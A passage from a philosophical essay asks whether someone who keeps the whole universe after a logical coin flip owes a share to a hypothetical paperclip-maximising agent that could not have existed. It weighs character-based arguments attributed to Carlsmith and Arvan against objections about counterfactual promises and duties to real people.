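The remaining answer is that you have a duty to be a certain kind of agent. Carlsmith's wish that aliens shouldn't have to fear us is partly about character, and one of Arvan's principles is that we should develop stable habits of fairness. On this view, someone who keeps the whole universe because a digit happened to be odd shows that she is fair only when she has to be, even though she doesn't wrong the impossible maximiser. This explains why her refusal to share seems shabby.

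It is less clear that a fair person would cooperate. People who reliably keep their promises don't usually feel bound by promises they would have made, and nobody thinks less of them. You can also be fair to everyone who exists, including agents too weak to return the favour, without giving anything to agents that couldn't have existed. Someone who gets used to making exceptions might soon make them for real partners too, which is a reason to be careful, but this exception is easy to recognise. And if the paperclips would use up matter that people at home need, a fair person has to think about what she owes those people too.
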